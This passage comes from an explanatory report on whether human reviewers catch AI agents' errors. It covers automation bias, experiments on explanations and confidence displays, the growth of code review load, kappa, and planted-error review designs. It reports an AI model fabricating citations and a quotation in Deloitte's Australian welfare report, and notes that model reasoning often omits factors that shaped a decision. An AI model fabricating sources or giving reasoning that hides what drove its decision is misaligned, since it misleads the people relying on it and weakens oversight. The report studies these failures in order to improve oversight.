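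Several research tools already rerun agents from a chosen step, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported how closely its restored runs matched the originals. Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, comes closest to having confirmed labels. Each of its 12,326 labels comes from replaying the beginning of a run, inserting one error and letting the run continue. Models do far better on it. In Deng and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 read the whole trace at once and found the step that caused the failure in 70% of 300 such runs, compared with 18% on the original benchmark. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, or the original benchmark's labels may be less reliable. Because each run contains only one inserted error, Who&When Pro can't show how often natural failures have more than one cause.

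## Does human review catch errors and justify trust?

An engineer can look for the cause of a failure only after someone has noticed it, and most teams rely on people reading outputs to do that. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 responses about systems in use or being piloted. Of those who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% had people check the outputs and 52% used a model to judge them.

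Only 31 people answered that question, so the percentages represent 23 and 16 respondents. The researchers found many respondents through their own events and professional networks. Respondents could also choose several methods, so the paper's statement that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation" is too strong. Other evidence still suggests that teams rely heavily on people. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study by Nahar and colleagues in which teams at Microsoft did most of their testing by hand. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

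Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams. All those that used a model judge combined it with human review. The judge scores its confidence in each output, experts check the low-scoring ones, and the team draws a random sample of the rest.

Suppose the shop adopts this pattern, with these invented figures. The judge flags 300 of last month's 6,000 returns as uncertain, so the head of returns reads all of those, plus a random 2% of the other 5,700, or 114. If the agent got 1% of the 5,700 wrong, they contain 57 errors. He can expect to see about one of them, and has about a 32% chance of seeing none. A sample of this size can alert him to a common problem, but it protects very few of the customers affected by errors.

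### Why have a person check, and why it may fail

People who know a domain can recognise failures that nobody thought to write a rule for, as the head of returns did when he noticed the missing addresses. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is why human checking is so common in customer support, personnel work and compliance. Software can test whether code runs, but the errors of an agent that handles insurance show up only much later, as financial losses or as patients waiting for approval. A reviewer can also take responsibility for a decision and reverse it, which matters to a customer even when the reviewer is no more accurate than the agent.

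The main objection to human review is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it can cause. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by confirming a refusal because the agent sounded sure. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem that the system didn't flag.

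A reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI system, so not every mistake is automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a stricter measure that counts cases where a person first judges correctly, then switches to the system's wrong answer.

It is unclear how far this applies to experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which had experts work on tasks from their own field. Many of the nine had paid online workers judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of the bias was much weaker in the studies that found it among experts on realistic tasks. The head of returns may therefore do better than most participants in the experiments below.

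He may still tire, and if the agent improves, he will see fewer errors and may get worse at noticing them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Reading a trace is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 99 good refusals in a row has a similar reason to stop looking closely.

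### What readers do with reasoning, explanations and confidence

Seeing a model's reasoning gives a reviewer more to check, but it can also persuade her to accept the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on people who couldn't easily check the answers. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

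| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Full written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers but didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four percentage points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, and the main text reports no significance tests, so that increase could easily be due to chance, as could the apparent benefit of giving arguments both for and against an answer.

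Participants' feeling that they understood the reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they found the written reasoning helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, but 56% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, 67% of their judgements were right.

Explanations helped much more in one of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with suggestions from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that 60% of the suggestions were right. People who saw only the suggestion answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, while those who also saw the model's explanation got 72.5%. When the suggestion was wrong, people found the right answer 27.5% of the time without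 the explanation and 47.5% of the time with it.

The paper reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from wrong suggestions, so one of them is presumably an error. The gain in accuracy is still large enough to take seriously, and participants scored above the 60% they would have reached by always following the model.

The same approach failed on visual puzzles. In an experiment with 100 people, adding an explanation to the model's suggested answer did not improve accuracy. In another, 27 people answered each puzzle first without help, then after seeing the model's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after the model's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

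The difference probably arises because a reader can check a verbal argument against the text of an LSAT question, while a description of a visual pattern is hard to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier work consistent with this, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task. The refused return is also easy to check, as long as the reviewer has the current policy in front of her.

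Showing the model's confidence had less effect. On the LSAT questions, people who saw probabilities for each option got 47.0% right, slightly less than those who saw only the suggestion. On the puzzles, the group with probabilities had the highest accuracy, but its lead over the other groups with AI help wasn't statistically significant. These results are a little disappointing, because simulations by Steyvers and colleagues had suggested that wording matched to the model's confidence would help readers.

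Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one piece of a model's reasoning about a moral situation shown in a picture and a short text. The reasoning was either clean or contained a planted error, and participants said whether it had a factual or logical mistake. They flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 16% of the clean texts, so the share of omissions they actually detected was lower than 39%. A confident tone made people less likely to flag an error but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system.

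Omissions were also the most frequent error when Park and colleagues examined model reasoning without planted errors. This weakens the hope that reviewers will compensate for unfaithful reasoning. If a surname influenced a decision but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reviewer has to notice the omission.

The way reasoning is presented may also affect how well reviewers find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats, some with a planted error. Participants picked the step with the error 95.5% of the time with plain step-by-step text, but only 57.1% of the time with a format that first sets out a plan and then carries it out, although more of them named the second format as their favourite. Plain text also produced the fewest false alarms, at 7.7%, compared with 20.8% for the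 worst format. These two percentages are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 trials and 5 in 24, which are too few to support a conclusion. The difference in locating errors is larger, but a team should still test it with its own reviewers before redesigning a screen.

### When the reviewer makes the result worse

The experiments above mostly count how many errors people catch, but reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If a reviewer had the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues measured for full written reasoning, and 950 of the 1,000 decisions she reviewed were right, she would catch 23 of the 50 errors and reject about 238 correct decisions, roughly ten for every error caught. Half the answers shown to Palod and colleagues' participants were wrong, and someone who expects few errors would presumably reject fewer answers, both right and wrong. Still, the example shows that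 review helps only if it is better than guesswork, and that reviewers need to tell right decisions from wrong ones more accurately as the model improves.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, described in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

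Trials with doctors have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. In a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI help than with conventional resources, but doctors using AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

This is a reason for the shop to give its head of returns the cases where he knows more than the agent, such as an unusual exchange or a customer with a special agreement. He adds little by recalculating 6,000 deadlines, which ordinary code could do.

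### A company whose output outgrew its reviewers

Software companies show what happens to review when models produce more work than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. By April 2026, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

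The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem more likely to have spread the same amount of attention over more work than to have grown careless, although they may also have read some of those pull requests carefully before approving them.

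He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. These results don't establish that the lost human review was unnecessary. Automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared may have been of simple changes. Some defects may also have surfaced only after the study ended, or been repaired without reversing the change. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the review that decides on merging has become more lenient or automatic. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out some harm to it.

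Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished when the paper weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat its code. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments than those from humans, even though they merged faster.

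None of these studies independently checked the code to count the errors that review had missed, so they measure how much review took place but not how effective it was at catching errors.

### When two reviewers disagree

One way to test the reviewers themselves is to have two of them grade the same traces. Suppose the head of returns and a colleague each read 100 traces. Both fail 30, both pass 50, and they disagree on 20. They agree on 80%, but some of that would happen even if they graded at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

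κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.80, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the 20 disagreements split evenly, each reviewer fails 40 traces and passes 60. By chance, both would fail a trace 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and both would pass it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so p_e is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, which means the reviewers achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

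Kappa can be low even when two reviewers agree on nearly every trace. If both fail one trace out of 100, both pass 93, and each fails three that the other passes, they agree on 94%. But because each fails only four traces, chance alone would produce about 92% agreement, and kappa is 0.22. When a failure is this rare, the shop learns more from reading the seven traces that at least one reviewer failed than from the agreement rate or kappa.

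The 20 traces the reviewers disagreed on in the first example are also the most useful to discuss. Some disagreements will come from a vague definition, some from reviewers changing their standards as they read, and some from mistakes, and each cause needs a different fix.

As with model judges, high agreement doesn't show that the reviewers are right. Two reviewers who both remember last year's policy would agree that the 40-day return was too late. If both passed every trace without reading it, their agreement would be 100%, and kappa would be undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

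### Designing a review

The simplest change is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. But deciding first can also make people stick to their own errors, as a 27-person experiment by Cohen and colleagues illustrates. Participants answered first, then saw the answer of an AI that they were told had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose only to about 50%. The more confident they had been at first, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting suggestion. Palod and colleagues mention a study by Bo and colleagues in which several remedies reduced over-reliance but failed to make reliance more appropriate overall.

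The order may matter less for experts. The 2026 trial with doctors compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion, and the doctors did better with either than with conventional resources.

Checking claims against sources has somewhat better support. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But in one of the studies by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a GPT-4 model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

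Which source the reviewer opens also matters. If the shop's screen links to the document the agent used, she will find last year's policy, read "30 days" and confirm the refusal. The screen should show the current policy, retrieved independently of the agent's search.

Another option is to show people arguments for both possible answers. Recchia and colleagues tried this with 192 people and a GPT-4 model that was right on 75% of the questions. It improved people's accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. It would suit decisions in which missing an error is far worse than making an unnecessary check.

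Planted errors are mainly a way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. The shop could mix 20 wrong refusals into the head of returns' queue, with a safeguard so that none reaches a customer, and count how many he catches. If he catches 14, his detection rate is 70%. If he also found seven real errors in the same period, the best estimate of the real total would be ten. With only 20 planted errors, his true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 86%, and he may find invented errors easier to spot than real ones. The manager would still have an estimate of how well he reviews, where previously she had only his signature. Planting errors may also keep a reviewer alert by making errors less rare.

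A second review of randomly chosen cases can estimate the same thing without inventing any errors. Suppose two people independently read the same 300 returns. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two-thirds. If she catches errors at that rate in general, her 10 are two-thirds of the total, which comes to

12 × 10 / 8 = 15 errors

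Together the two reviewers found 14 errors, so about one remains. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The error estimate is too low if some errors are hard for any reviewer to find, because those appear on neither list.

Of these designs, sources and prior judgement have the most direct experimental support, though mostly from short tasks with non-experts. The case for planted errors and random second reviews rests more on arithmetic than on trials showing that they improve decisions, but they let a team measure how well its own review works.

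### Trust and warranted reliance

Trust is an attitude, and a company can raise it with a fluent explanation or a note that a person has approved the result. Reliance is warranted when people act on outputs only as far as the evidence of their accuracy supports, and trust can be higher or lower than that evidence justifies. In the study by Park and colleagues, readers trusted the system more when they agreed with the model's verdict, and those who trusted it more tended to detect fewer errors.

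In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of respondents gave higher productivity as a reason for using agents, and 12% gave lower risk. The interviewed teams commonly measured time saved. A manager who has to justify relying on the shop's agent also needs to know how many errors remain after review and how many correct decisions the reviewers overturned.

Neither figure helps a customer contest a refusal. She needs a reason she can check and a reviewer with the authority to change the decision.

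A case from Australia shows how unchecked errors can undermine trust. In 2025 the government published a report on automated penalties in the welfare system, which it had agreed to pay the consultancy Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to write. In October that year, the Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had found references in it to works that don't exist. He became suspicious because the report credited a colleague with a book outside her field that he had never heard of. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

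Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed in the new version that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations still stood, but a senator demanded a full refund. Deloitte did not confirm that the model had produced the errors, though language models typically make errors of this kind. Looking up each reference would have exposed the errors before publication, and that check requires far less expertise than judging the report's conclusions.

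Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the logging duties.

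The article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A company could teach its staff about automation bias, give them a stop button and still have reviewers who approve almost everything. The rule that two people must confirm a match comes closest to a tested design, but its value depends on the second person not knowing what the first decided.

### A trial on real decisions

To test whether review justifies the trust placed in it, a company could randomly assign real decisions to three groups. In the first group, the agent would decide alone. In the second, reviewers would check the agent's decisions as they do now. In the third, reviewers would decide before seeing the agent's decision, with the current policy open. Auditors who didn't know which group a case came from would then determine the right decision, and count the errors that remained and the right decisions that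 reviewers had overturned.

If the agent alone gets 5% of returns wrong and review lowers this to 3%, each group needs about 1,500 audited cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The shop handles enough returns to audit that many within a month. It would need to run the test for longer to learn whether reviewers get worse as they tire or as errors become rarer. It would also need to use its own staff as reviewers, because the weakest evidence in this field comes from studies of people with no stake in the task.

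Managers would have good grounds for relying on review if reviewed decisions were clearly more accurate than the agent's own, across companies and kinds of work. If they were no more accurate, a customer would still know from a reviewer's approval whom to hold responsible, but the approval would be no reason to believe the decision was right.
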